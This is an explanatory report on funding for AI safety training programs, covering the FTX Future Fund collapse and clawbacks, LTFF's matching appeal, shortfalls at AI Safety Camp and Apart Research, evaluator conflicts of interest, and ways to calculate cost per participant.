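In its funding request on Manifund, MATS listed employers that had hired its alumni, organisations they had founded and papers they had written. It also discussed ways the program could fail, such as choosing the wrong scholars or training more people than the field could employ. This information helps donors judge whether MATS attracts able people, but not how much of the alumni's success is due to MATS.

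Several donors described what they had seen firsthand. Tristan Hume was impressed by the people he met on visits, and mentioned a scholar whose work had informed Anthropic's interpretability team. Neel Nanda, who had mentored at MATS, thought some of his scholars had gone on to very high-impact roles. But he gave only a token sum because he considered MATS too large a funding opportunity for the donors taking part.

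Habryka made a similar point on Manifund about the research organisation Epoch, writing that the best argument against most people there funding it was that large funders could and probably would. If large funders would have covered the full cost anyway, a small donor's gift mainly saves them money. MATS told its donors that money from varied sources let it run larger programs with more diverse research, and said they had paid for about 11 additional scholars. Even if that figure is right, a larger funder might otherwise have paid for those places.

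### Conflicts of interest

The people who know a program best are often its mentors, alumni, former colleagues and friends. A funder who excluded them all would lose much of the available knowledge about small programs.

Evaluators in the S-process cannot veto a program. This protects unusual programs, but one friend among the evaluators may be enough to get a program funded. SFF has had rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest, but outsiders cannot easily check how well those rules work because three of the twelve evaluators in 2025 chose to remain anonymous.

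Nate Soares, one of the named evaluators, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was recommended for $1,607,000 in that round. Only $46,000 of that came from the Main Track, where he was an evaluator. This is consistent with him staying out of the decision, but doesn't prove that he did.

Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so an evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. The fee compensates them for work that SFF's evaluators found hard to fit in, but it also gives them a reason to attract as much money as they can. Habryka runs the platform, is an evaluator himself, and selects the others, except any that funders bring. His main safeguard is that funders can read most evaluations, watch evaluators argue with each other, and withdraw at any time before the round closes. He estimates that a funder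 needs about ten hours to decide which evaluators to trust.

Mowshowitz worries that people will treat him differently once he can direct large sums, and that his own judgement will suffer. He says this has not happened through his work for SFF, but he plans to watch for it at Lightcone Commons.

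## The collapse of FTX and the money that did not arrive

In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its grantmaking arm, the FTX Future Fund, stopped paying. Many grantees never received the money they had been awarded. Others had already received their grants but spent up to two years unsure whether they could keep them.

Funding volatility means large changes in a program's funding that its organisers could not plan for. FTX's collapse caused it in three ways. The Future Fund had promised grants that it never paid. FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects the company's remaining assets for its creditors, could ask grantees to return money the fund had already paid. Organisations had also planned around money that nobody had promised them yet, such as the renewal of a current grant.

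Suppose a bootcamp wins $300,000, payable in three equal instalments, and spends $20,000 a month. Its funder fails after the first instalment, when the bootcamp has $40,000 left. The organisers thought they had 12 months of runway, counting the $200,000 still to come, and now they have two. If the bootcamp has to return the first instalment to the funder's estate, it will owe $100,000 and have only $40,000 to pay it with. The organisers may also have signed a long lease because they expected a renewal, and any loss on that lease will not appear in a list of unpaid grants.

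### What the Future Fund gave

The Future Fund launched at the end of February 2022 as part of the philanthropy of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion (Fortune, 2022). Four months after the launch, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. LTFF gave about a quarter of that amount in nine years. By September 1, the Future Fund's total had reached $160 million.

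AI accounted for 76 of the 262 grants and about $20 million. Of the 76, 60 were chosen by regrantors, more than 100 people to whom the Future Fund had given budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. The fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours, so a newcomer who knew a regrantor could get a quick answer, but it did not publish the regrantors' names. Many of these grants supported one person. More than 30 went to people developing their skills or changing careers, in amounts from $1,450 to $175,000. The fund also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to study or do research over the summer, mostly in AI safety.

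Several larger awards went to programs and projects for students:

| Recipient | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $5,000,000 | Scholarships and a summer program for high-school students |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1,500,000 | Alignment theory research with students and collaborators |
| Non-trivial Pursuits | $1,000,000 | Career planning and skills for students |
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | Nine weeks of study for up to 100 students |
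| Ray Amjad | $300,000 | An international search for talented young people |

Of these, only ML Safety Scholars, which taught machine learning as well as safety, was strictly an AI safety training program. The others supported a professor's research group or looked for able young people to work on a range of problems. The fund had separate categories for effective altruism and for "exceptional people", so its $20 million for AI probably excludes some of what it spent on future safety researchers.

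People also had reason to expect much more money. The fund had set aside over $100 million for regrantors to use by the end of September, and they had used about $31 million by mid-June. More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. Beckstead and colleagues expected to make another $25 million of grants soon. A student or small program could reasonably have planned around a second grant, even without a promise of one.

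### The promises it did not keep

The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In an open letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), the staff wrote that they were "devastated" about the many grants the fund had committed to and now looked unable to pay. Grantees still waiting for a transfer had lost both the money and their contacts at the fund.

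Five months later, Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, found that some researchers at leading universities still had not received money the fund had promised them. A Cambridge student had dropped out after a grant fell through. Someone in that position may have turned down other funding that was no longer available, and so could lose more than the value of the grant.

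Grants payable over several years were especially at risk. Fortune reported that another Bankman-Fried charity had put on hold its remaining payments to the news organisation ProPublica, due in April 2023 and April 2024. A long grant gives an organisation security only while the funder can pay, and an organisation that hires permanent staff relying on one has more to lose if the later payments stop.

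ML Safety Scholars was less exposed to this risk because its students finished the summer program before FTX failed. But the FTX estate later investigated $6.5 million in FTX payments to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that ran the program, according to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*. The program's award could account for only a small part of that sum.

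### Grants the estate wanted back

US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company's estate reclaim some gifts the company made before it failed, even from recipients who did not know about any fraud. Lawyers call this a "clawback". The money goes to creditors, who included FTX's customers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, decided to return its $1.25 million grant without waiting for a demand. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever its legal status. It set the money aside and had returned it by 2024, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC called the decision straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were willing to replace it. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had spent the money on work they would not otherwise have done.

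AI Safety Camp had no such supporters. It had received grants that came from FTX, and it froze $255,000 in case the estate claimed the money. That was more than four times what the camp later budgeted for a minimal edition. In early 2023 it asked Open Philanthropy to replace the money. Open Philanthropy declined, and it also turned down a similar request from at least one other field-building organisation. The camp could not safely spend the frozen money on organisers' salaries, and within months it was short of funds.

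Grantees that had spent their grants on property could not return the money as easily as those that still held cash. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Chasing $5M Spent on 'Right-Wing' Conference Venue* describes the estate's attempt to recover about $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure's venue.

Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds, agreed to settle with the FTX estate. In a reply to Habryka, its representative assured donors that it had already secured the money and would not use donations made to specific projects, except those that came from FTX. The settlement therefore does not explain why LTFF ran short.

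The estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Some of these nonprofits worked outside AI safety, and some of the gifts came from other parts of FTX, so the sum cannot be subtracted from the Future Fund's total. The estate's lawyers concluded that pursuing the smallest gifts would cost more than it recovered. Of the fund's first 262 grants, 119 were below $50,000, and those 119 totaled only about $2 million. Many people with grants of that size still received letters asking for repayment.

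The estate had until November 2024 to sue grantees, and it does not appear to have sought an extension. Grantees who had signed agreements to extend the deadline could still be sued after that date, and the law in other countries might allow more time for claims. A grantee in New Zealand did not expect to be certain of avoiding a claim until six years had passed. The long uncertainty may have mattered more to small recipients than the final claim, since they had to decide each month whether to spend money they might owe.

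### Why the published totals are too high

A widely used estimate based on the Future Fund's grants database puts the fund's AI safety giving from February to August 2022 at about $32 million. The database recorded awards, some of which may never have been paid. An award of "up to" $490,000 might also have been paid only in part. Such a total can also include the full value of grants that recipients later returned, as ARC did.

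The estimate stops at the start of August because recipients were more likely to have to return later grants. It therefore misses any money the fund paid between August and November that grantees kept. But because some grants were never paid or were returned, $32 million is a better measure of how much the fund intended to give AI safety organisations than of how much they were able to spend.

Press reports at the time gave a much larger figure of more than $530 million, given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million was FTX's equity investment in Anthropic, so it was not available to bootcamps or students.

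### More applicants for other funders

People who had lost FTX grants now needed another funder, as did those who would have applied to FTX in 2023. Lightspeed Grants received around 600 applications for its first round, which had about $5 million, or about $8,300 per application. The Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to many donors at once, received about 500. By July 2023, people who made alignment grants were saying that they had more good projects than money, after years of complaining of the opposite.

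That was mostly hearsay, and a large number of applications does not prove that good ones were rejected. But a fund that receives many more applications on the same budget must raise its bar. EA Funds expected LTFF to reject projects that other funders would have considered good enough.

Other donors replaced part of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grew from about $18 million in 2022 to about $42 million in 2023, including some of the Lightspeed money. That $24 million increase was about three-quarters of the Future Fund's $32 million for AI safety, though SFF also funds other causes. But SFF's rounds were slow, which made them a poor substitute for regrantors. A student who wanted $5,000 for the summer was more likely to turn to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

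Programs backed by Open Philanthropy fared better. Open Philanthropy awarded money for MATS's third cohort in the month FTX failed, and for the fourth the following June. Between the two cohorts, its awards to AI Safety Support fell by about a fifth and those to BERI by about four-fifths, which may reflect a tighter budget or different plans.

### The appeal for LTFF

In August 2023, EA Funds announced that LTFF was short of money and that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy wanted to separate. Open Philanthropy had supplied a large part of LTFF's budget over the previous year, paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, and employed LTFF's chair. The Future Fund's closure had made both organisations more eager to have another independent grantmaker.

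Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 from other donors over six months, up to $3.5 million, instead of a fixed grant. EA Funds hoped that small projects would depend less on one funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Some of EA Funds' own fund managers had felt they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Open Philanthropy's grantmaker thought necessary.

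LTFF's managers believed they could spend $1 million a month on projects above their funding bar. They expected $120,000 a month in donations, which Open Philanthropy's match would raise to $360,000. That left a gap of $640,000 a month, or $3.84 million over six months.

EA Funds calculated that about $1.3 million in additional donations would close the gap, since each extra dollar would bring two more. But this would have required a $4 million match, which was above the limit.

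| LTFF over six months | Expected | Gap closed, ignoring the limit | Gap closed, within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | $0.72M | $2.00M | $2.50M |
| Open Philanthropy's match | $1.44M | $4.00M | $3.50M |
| Total | $2.16M | $6.00M | $6.00M |

Open Philanthropy would stop matching when donations reached $1.75 million, leaving LTFF with $5.25 million. Donors would have to supply the last $750,000 without a match. In total, they would need to give about $1.8 million more than expected, which is $500,000 more than EA Funds had calculated. The EA Infrastructure Fund, LTFF's sister fund for community-building, had the same offer but could have closed its gap within the limit, with a match of about $3.2 million.

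At first, the match did little to reduce LTFF's financial dependence on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40% of LTFF's money in 2022, and under the 2-to-1 match it would supply two-thirds of the new money until it reached the limit. But the match let outside donors direct some of Open Philanthropy's money to LTFF, whether or not Open Philanthropy would have chosen to give LTFF that much. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained that the matching money would probably otherwise have gone to its other longtermist grants, which aim to improve the long-term future. The offer excluded the largest donors because replacing one dominant funder with another would have defeated its purpose.

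By September, an LTFF manager estimated the funding gap at $450,000 a month. LTFF made about $6.7 million of grants in 2023, or roughly $560,000 a month, and its managers thought they could have made good use of almost twice as much.

### How much of the shortage FTX caused

The Future Fund was large enough to have prevented most of the shortfall. It had awarded $160 million in six months, while LTFF's funding gap was $640,000 a month, or $7.7 million a year. The Future Fund's regrantors had been making the same kinds of grants to individuals as LTFF. The fund's collapse also increased competition for the remaining donors, and EA Funds noted that many other projects had to spend more time raising money.

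Donations to LTFF had also fallen over the previous year. EA Funds thought this was partly because cryptocurrencies and technology shares had done badly. These losses are hard to separate from the loss of FTX, since the fall in cryptocurrencies also helped to bring FTX down. EA Funds' head admitted spending relatively little time on keeping donors. Replacing Open Philanthropy's fixed grant with a match then made LTFF's income depend more on those donors.

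Open Philanthropy was not short of money in the same way, and planned to increase its giving across all causes from $650 million in 2022 to $700 million in 2023. But in September 2023 it had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, and its teams for catastrophic risks were hiring for 16 roles. It could not assess every plausible application, so a larger budget alone would not have helped everyone who had lost an FTX grant. LTFF also had staffing problems. In April 2023 it had four permanent managers and five guest managers, and Bergal was about to step down as chair (Bergal, 2023).

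The number of people seeking money would probably have grown anyway. Very rough estimates put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at 20 in late 2016 and 300 in September 2022, and public interest in AI rose sharply soon afterwards. The Future Fund added to this growth by paying people to enter the field, and some of them would have needed another grant in 2023, when their first funder was gone.

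FTX's collapse was probably the largest cause of the funding shortage for individuals and small projects, because it removed a fast and generous funder that had sought them out. It mattered less to programs that relied on Open Philanthropy. Their funding depended more on whether Open Philanthropy's few grantmakers had time to consider them and liked them.

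## Programs that ran short of money, 2023 to 2025

AI Safety Camp warned publicly in January 2024 that it might have to close, and Apart Research did the same in June 2025. Both survived. The camp's finances are better documented because its organisers published several budgets and most of the donations appear on Manifund.

### AI Safety Camp

The camp's income was uneven long before FTX collapsed. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen, who has helped organise the camp since it began, recalled running the third and fourth editions on very little money. He considers those two editions the camp's weakest. He recalled that the camp then received $120,000 from two funders in 2021, including $85,000 from LTFF.

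The worst shortage began in June 2023, when AI Safety Camp froze its FTX money and no longer had enough to pay three staff for a year. The operations coordinator had to leave. The other two, Ellen and Linda Linsefors, decided to run one more edition as volunteers. According to the camp's appeal for its tenth edition, it still had $99,000 from SFF, but that money was reserved for participants' stipends and could not be used to pay staff.

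By January 2024 the camp's ninth edition was under way, with 130 participants on 26 projects, and the organisers had spent a month trying to raise money for a tenth. A basic version would cost $58,000, almost all of it to pay two organisers $7,000 a month for four months. For $313,000, the camp could pay three organisers for six months and offer $185,000 in stipends. The camp had so far received a private gift of €5,000 and $7,000 in pledges on Manifund, which would lapse unless pledges reached $28,000.

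AI Safety Camp warned that without funding it might not run another edition, because its organisers could not afford to work unpaid again. At the camp's usual rate, $28,000 would pay two organisers for two months. The organisers thought that might be enough for a minimal edition, in which they would help research leads get started and then leave them to finish alone.

Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks, and the pledges passed the threshold. Two gifts of $15,000 would have been enough by themselves. Ellen's Manifund account shows a total of about $68,000 in donations for the tenth edition. Later in 2024 the organisers found enough money to pay themselves for both the ninth and tenth editions, though they did not name the source of the money in their announcement.

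The tenth edition ran from January to April 2025 and cost $189,000. Salaries for three organisers came to $110,000. Stipends came to $76,000, about two-fifths of the stipend amount in the larger budget, and only research leads and people from low-income countries could receive one. The shortage reduced what participants were paid but not how many took part. The camp had 32 projects, up 19%, and 405 applications, up 65%.

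The appeal for the eleventh edition was open by January 2025, with a goal of $300,000. The organisers needed $40,000 to run a full edition. With only $15,000, they would have supported ten projects instead. They raised about $45,000, including $32,020 from two donors, and SFF later gave more in its 2025 round. The eleventh edition went ahead without the third organiser the camp wanted. Linsefors had stepped down, and she said this was mainly because she was tired of organising.

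In late January 2026, AI Safety Camp had no pledges for a twelfth edition and needed at least $20,000 by March 6. It then received a single gift of $40,000.

| Edition | Goal | Minimum | Donations on Manifund | Largest gifts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | $58,000 to $313,000 | $28,000 | $68,000 | Two of $15,000 | Ran in early 2025 |
| Eleventh | $300,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 | $20,000 and $12,020 | Ran in early 2026 |
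| Twelfth | $90,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | Funded above the minimum, no dates given |

In each of these campaigns, one or two private donors gave enough for the camp to pass its funding minimum. Small gifts showed that many former participants liked the camp, but the small gifts alone would not have paid for an edition.

The camp had also raised $20,000 on another website, so its donors had given about $60,000 of the $110,000 that SFF was willing to match. If SFF confirmed all of those gifts, the camp has enough for at least a modest twelfth edition. For each of the last two editions, the camp recruited team members until mid or late November and began in January. On that schedule the next edition would begin in January 2027, but the camp's fundraising pages do not give a date.

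The camp has not resumed its in-person version. In its appeal for the tenth edition, it said it might do so if it raised enough money, but it held the tenth and eleventh editions online.

### Apart Research

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons where newcomers attempt a small piece of safety research, and then supports some of them through longer programs. In June 2025 it asked for $954,800 by June 30 to cover the next 12 months. The budget was $691,200 for eight full-time staff, $156,000 for program costs such as software and travel, and $107,600 for overheads. Half the money would keep it going for about six months. It said that without enough funding it would have to disband a team it had spent two and a half years building.

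After the appeal, one of Apart's own donors asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* (2025), why an organisation with eight staff had no reserves and only three weeks to raise money. A member of Apart's team replied that Apart had expected LTFF to renew its support because it had done more with its last grant than it had promised, but LTFF turned it down. By Apart's account, its application was the second-highest rated of those its LTFF grantmaker was handling, but LTFF was short of money and could not afford a grant of that size.

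Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped, and several funders had taken a long time to answer. Apart had other income, including sponsorship and large research grants, but much of it was restricted to particular projects. It depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF for general support. Its representative admitted it could have started the campaign earlier.

Apart also thought it had put too few personal stories in its grant applications, and it used many in the campaign. It described an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do, "largely because of our event". A story like this can show that a program changed someone's career but not how often that happens, which a funder needs to know to compare Apart with other programs.

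Early in the campaign, Manifund had recorded only $346 toward a minimum of $10,000, though Apart Research was also taking donations on its own website. The team did not disband, evidently because it found money from this campaign or other funders. In a later appeal, Apart said it was operating at capacity and sought gifts of $1,000 to $12,500 to take more of its qualified applicants.

### What a late grant costs

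When a program raises money for one cohort at a time, its staff have to start work on the next before they know whether funders will support it. AI Safety Camp must choose its projects before it can advertise them to team members in the autumn. If funders approve a grant for a January edition in December, the organisers have already either worked for months without assured funding or taken other jobs.

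Suppose a program has two organisers who together cost $10,000 a month. They need four months to prepare a cohort and three months to run it. To start the next cohort in January, they must begin preparing on September 1, the day the program's money runs out. One funder could give $70,000 that day, and another could give $100,000, but not until December 1.

If the organisers receive $70,000 in September, they spend all of it preparing and running the cohort on time. If they have to wait until December, they leave. Finding two replacements then takes December and January and costs $5,000. The new organisers learn the job in February and March before beginning the seven months of work.

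| | $70,000 in September | $100,000 in December |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new organisers | None | $5,000 |
| Two months learning the job | None | $20,000 |
| Preparing and running the cohort | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Left over | None | $5,000 |
| Cohort begins | January | August |

The later grant is $30,000 larger, but $25,000 of the difference is spent on replacing people, and the cohort starts seven months late. Some applicants will have made other plans by August. The new organisers may also do the job less well at first, which is not included in the table.

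The larger grant is clearly better if the organisers can work unpaid from September to November, in effect lending the program three months' wages. The cohort then begins on time, and the December grant covers the organisers' $30,000 in back pay and the remaining $40,000 of costs, leaving the program with $30,000.

Ellen and Linsefors worked on the ninth edition of AI Safety Camp with no guarantee of pay. They eventually found money for back pay, but they could not have worked this way a second time. Only people with savings or another income can wait to be paid, which limits who can run a program. A funder could remove most of the risk by lending the $30,000 in September, or by approving a small part of the grant early, as SFF's speculators do.

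The example supports the camp's argument about the cost of restarting only for a pause of a few months. Replacing the two organisers costs $25,000, and keeping them on full pay costs more than that after two and a half months. A funder who expects no money for another year might do better to let them go, unless the program has knowledge or contacts that new people could not rebuild.

### What a refusal shows

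In a comment on the warning that AI Safety Camp posted in January 2024, the safety researcher Thomas Kwa asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. He put the chance that funders had a good reason for declining to support it at more than 30%, and he thought donors should hear the argument.

Kwa knew from colleagues that the camp used to be good but saw no particular reason to think it still was. He expected the strongest applicants to go to newer programs with more prestige, such as MATS. Only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. He also doubted that Ellen could tell good research from bad, because Ellen had shared writing that Kwa was 90% sure was worthless. Finally, the camp's claim to produce a new researcher for $12,000 to $30,000 came from an evaluation that the camp itself had commissioned.

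The replies came mainly from people who had attended. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had given the €5,000. He wrote that he might never have entered the field without the 2022 edition, and that he thought four of the six people on his team had been to one of the camps. He did not find the fall in publications convincing because the list held only eight papers since 2018. He had not been impressed by the competence of the field's funders, and thought their refusal to support a project was weak evidence against it.

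Rejection is weaker evidence that a program is weak when funders have less money. Suppose 200 programs apply, half of them strong and half weak. A funder with plenty of money rejects 10 of the strong programs and 70 of the weak ones, so 12.5% of the rejected programs are strong. A funder short of money rejects 60 of the strong programs and 90 of the weak ones, so 40% of the rejected programs are strong, not far below the 50% among all applicants.

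A second rejection is further evidence that a program is weak only if the second funder judges it independently. If another funder, equally short of money, makes its own assessment of those 150 rejected programs and turns down the same proportions of strong and weak ones, it rejects 36 strong programs and 81 weak ones. Strong programs then make up 31% of those rejected twice, compared with 40% of those rejected once. If the second funder relies on the first one's evaluator, the share stays at 40%.

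The same person assessed AI Safety Camp for both SFF and LTFF, so their refusals to fund it were not independent, though they would have looked that way to a donor counting refusals. According to AI Safety Camp, he had been too busy to look closely, but guessed that he was not very interested in most of its projects or in its work on stopping dangerous AI development.

Some grants were missing because no one had applied for them. By early 2024 the camp had asked Open Philanthropy only to replace the frozen FTX money. It had not applied for ordinary support, because it thought it did not fit any of Open Philanthropy's programs. Open Philanthropy later considered funding the camp and declined. One observer guessed that Ellen's political activism had made him too awkward to fund. The head of the Open Philanthropy team responsible replied that the camp leaders' involvement in protests had played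 no part in the decision, but did not give the reasons for it.

Kwa was right that at least one funder had a reason other than lack of money. Habryka, who evaluated the camp for LTFF, said he was enthusiastic about only a few of the people chosen to lead projects and thought the leads were markedly worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only those few people's projects but decided against it. He still thought well of LTFF's grants to earlier camps, so praise from their attendees does not answer his objection. Bushnaq's edition had established researchers as mentors, and the later ones mostly did not.

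In a reply to a donor under Ellen's appeal, Linsefors called this one person's opinion. She suspected that the camp's new format had led Habryka to judge it by its list of projects, when most of the benefit came from what people learned. She also noted that he stopped supporting the camp around when the whole field lost funding. His standards may have risen while the camp's quality fell, and it is impossible to tell from his refusal alone how much each contributed.

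In the year before the eleventh edition's appeal, the camp received $30,000 from SFF's speculators but nothing from its main round. One piece of feedback came from someone who called themselves "a big believer in this project". The rest was a general explanation that SFF had about 100 projects to consider and that money was tighter. In 2025, SFF recommended $200,000 for the camp. The camp had not changed much in a year, apart from losing one of its most experienced organisers, so the increase probably had more to do with SFF's evaluators and budget than with changes at the camp.

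Donors also copy each other. Austin Chen gave the eleventh edition $1,000 but hesitated to give much more, partly because he could not understand why others were not keen, and he admitted that he was mostly deferring to what he had read. Favourable opinions can spread the same way. In the recommendation that the camp quotes in its appeals, Mowshowitz wrote that "everyone says they are great".

Refusing to fund a program can also make it worse. Chen wondered whether the camp was in a cycle in which organisers left for lack of money and funders then held back for lack of organisers. Linsefors denied leaving for that reason. But she had said in 2024 that with more staff the camp could help research leads improve their projects. The quality of those projects was Habryka's main objection. If she was right, any weakness in the projects may have been partly the result of earlier refusals to fund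 the camp.

The most useful evidence would be the funders' reasons for refusing, recorded at the time. Those reasons would show whether a funder rejected a program only because its budget had been cut or would have rejected it with any budget. If Apart's account is accurate, its rejection was of the first kind, and LTFF's refusal should hardly have worried other donors. Funders could publish which kind of rejection it was without criticising anyone in detail. At present, programs usually have to report the feedback themselves, and they have an obvious interest in making it sound favourable.

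For AI Safety Camp, someone could also test Habryka's claim that quality fell after 2021. Independent reviewers could rate work from earlier and later editions without knowing which edition it came from. They could also compare what participants did in the two years after each edition, so that earlier groups would not benefit from having had longer to publish. If the later groups did much worse despite having similar experience when they joined, that would support Habryka's judgement. If they did about as well, that would support Bushnaq's distrust of the funders.

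Kwa wanted to count the research that the camp's recent participants had gone on to produce, but did not have time. Linsefors thought this was "not a bad idea", though a lot of work, and said it would be harder to know how far the most successful alumni would have got without the camp. Praise from alumni is weaker evidence, because people who left the field rarely comment on fundraising posts, though Linsefors did mention one participant who regretted joining and thought the time would have been better spent learning elsewhere.

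## What one participant costs

AI Safety Camp has put its cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant, while a fellow at Anthropic receives about $125,000 in pay and computing funds. The programs differ greatly, and so do the methods used to calculate such figures. Some figures leave out staff costs, some count only the stipend, and some give the cost of adding one participant rather than the average.

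### Four ways to measure cost

Full cost per participant is all spending on a program, including staff and overheads, divided by the number of participants. Marginal cost per participant is the extra spending needed to admit one more. Cost per week is the full cost per participant divided by the program's length in weeks. Cost per completer is all spending divided by the number of people who finish.

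A hypothetical five-week bootcamp has 30 participants, three of whom leave early. It spends £210,000 on staff, teaching and an office however many people come, and £5,000 on travel, housing and meals for each of the 30, for a total of £360,000.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost per participant | £360,000 ÷ 30 | £12,000 |
| Marginal cost per participant | Travel, housing and meals for one more | £5,000 |
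| Cost per week | £12,000 ÷ 5 | £2,400 |
| Cost per completer | £360,000 ÷ 27 | £13,333 |

A donor needs the marginal cost to decide whether to pay for a 31st place, and the full cost to decide whether the bootcamp should exist at all. The marginal figure holds only while the bootcamp has a spare desk and a teacher with time. If adding a 31st participant means hiring another teaching assistant for £8,000, that place costs £13,000, which is more than the average.

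Cost per completer matters most for free online courses, which people can easily abandon. If half the participants drop out, the cost per completer is twice the cost per participant.

### Costs that budgets leave out

A participant who leaves a job paying $150,000 a year forgoes about $34,600 during a 12-week fellowship. If the fellowship pays $19,200, that person still loses about $15,400, less the value of any free housing and meals. The total cost to everyone is the program's spending plus this $15,400. Adding the full $34,600 instead would count the stipend twice.

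Mentors often work unpaid. SPAR's volunteer mentors each give roughly 26 to 130 hours per round. If an hour of their time is worth $100 and each has four mentees, the donated time is worth between $650 and $3,250 per mentee.

Donated computing has been a smaller omission, at least at MATS. In 2026, OpenAI gave MATS $120,000 worth of access, or $1,000 for each of the summer cohort's 120 fellows. Providing it probably cost OpenAI less than that.

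The cost of office space is harder to estimate because ARENA's host, the London Initiative for Safe AI, also received £563,600 in general support from Open Philanthropy, some of which may have paid for space that ARENA used.

### Costs by format

These figures are not like for like, so the fourth column matters as much as the third.

| Program and date | Length | Cost per participant | What the figure includes | Source |
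|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Online course** | | | | |
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | 30 hours | About $150 | Discussion leader's time only | Estimate below |
| **Part-time remote project** | | | | |
| AI Safety Camp, 2024 | 3 months | $600 to $3,000 | Organisers, plus stipends at the top of the range | AI Safety Camp |
| SPAR, 2026 | 3 months | $1,300 to $1,700 | Base salaries of Kairos's staff | Estimate below |
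| **Bootcamp** | | | | |
| ARENA, fourth run, 2024 | 4–5 weeks | £7,450 (about $9,600) | One grant, no stipends | ARENA and Open Philanthropy |
| **Full-time fellowship** | | | | |
| LASR Labs, latest terms | 13 weeks | £15,000 | Stipend only | LASR Labs |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 10 weeks | $35,000 | Everything except staff time | MATS |
| MATS, 2026 | 12 weeks | $40,800 | One additional fellow | Kidd |
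| Anthropic, 2026 | 4 months | About $125,000 | Stipend and computing | Anthropic |
| **Extension** | | | | |
| MATS, latest terms | 6 months | $46,080 | Stipend only | MATS |

The BlueDot Impact figure of $150 a person assumes that discussion leaders earn $75 an hour and prepare for an hour before each discussion. The 30-hour technical course has about six two-hour discussions, in groups of about nine, so each group costs about $1,350 to teach. The full cost is higher, because BlueDot also writes the course and selects the participants. Dividing BlueDot's $25.6 million grant from 2025 by the 10,000 people it has trained would not give the full cost per person, because most of them took a course before the grant, and the grant is general support that can also pay for other things.

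AI Safety Camp's range comes from dividing possible budgets of $60,000 and $300,000 by about 100 participants. Its tenth edition later cost $189,000 for 32 projects. If each team had five people, as in the ninth edition, about 160 people took part, at a cost of roughly $1,200 each, including $475 in stipends.

The estimate for SPAR assumes that Kairos pays each of its twelve employees the base salary it advertises for generalists, $105,000 to $145,000, and that SPAR runs two rounds a year with 500 mentees each. Kairos's staff also run workshops and an incubator, so only part of their pay goes toward SPAR. But the estimate leaves out benefits, computing and prizes.

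Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2024* (2024) gives ARENA's grant as £245,895, or about $318,272. Divided among 33 participants, that is £7,451 each, or about £1,490 a week for those who stayed all five weeks. The actual cost per participant was higher if ARENA had other income for this run, or lower if some of the grant paid for something else. ARENA attributes its low marginal cost to covering only travel and accommodation.

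ARENA's cost per participant has probably risen since. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025* (2025) describes a further grant of £817,200. That is about £9,100 per participant if the grant paid for three bootcamps of 30 people, or about £13,600 if it paid for two.

Anthropic's fellowship costs the most per participant of the programs in the table. Anthropic pays each fellow $3,850 a week, which Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts at just over $65,000 for four months. It also provides about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $60,000 over the same period. These figures exclude staff, mentors and office space. Anthropic may not count all of this as a training cost, because the fellows also do research, and more than 80% of those in earlier cohorts produced papers.

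### The price of one more MATS scholar

MATS has quoted its marginal cost per scholar in several appeals, and the figure has risen by two-thirds in about two years. MATS asked for $24,400 a scholar for summer 2024. Kidd asked for $35,000 for summer 2025 and later quoted $40,800 for the 2026 programs.

MATS uses these figures to calculate what individual donors achieved. It credited donations through Manifund with funding 8.5 additional scholars in winter 2023–24 at $22,400 each, which implies donations of about $190,000. The fraction suggests that MATS divided the donations by the marginal cost rather than counting particular people. At $35,000 per scholar, the same donations would have supported 5.4 scholars. MATS later raised its count to about 11, which appears to be a running total.

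Extra money adds a scholar only if funding limits the size of the cohort. In 2024, MATS told donors that it no longer needed funding for its summer program, though it would still accept donations for the next one. Further donations to the summer program would not have added any scholars, whatever the marginal cost.

The cost of adding a scholar also depends on which budget has run out. In winter 2023–24, cutting the stipend by $10 an hour made room for about 18 more scholars. The cut saved $4,000 per scholar over ten weeks, or $252,000 for the cohort of 63, which would pay for only 11 people at $22,400 each. But the stipends came out of AI Safety Support's separate grant of $732,631 from Open Philanthropy, which covers about 61 stipends at the lower rate and 46 at the higher one. That difference of 15 is much closer to 18. The cut made room for so many because other money was already available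 for the extra scholars' housing and desks.

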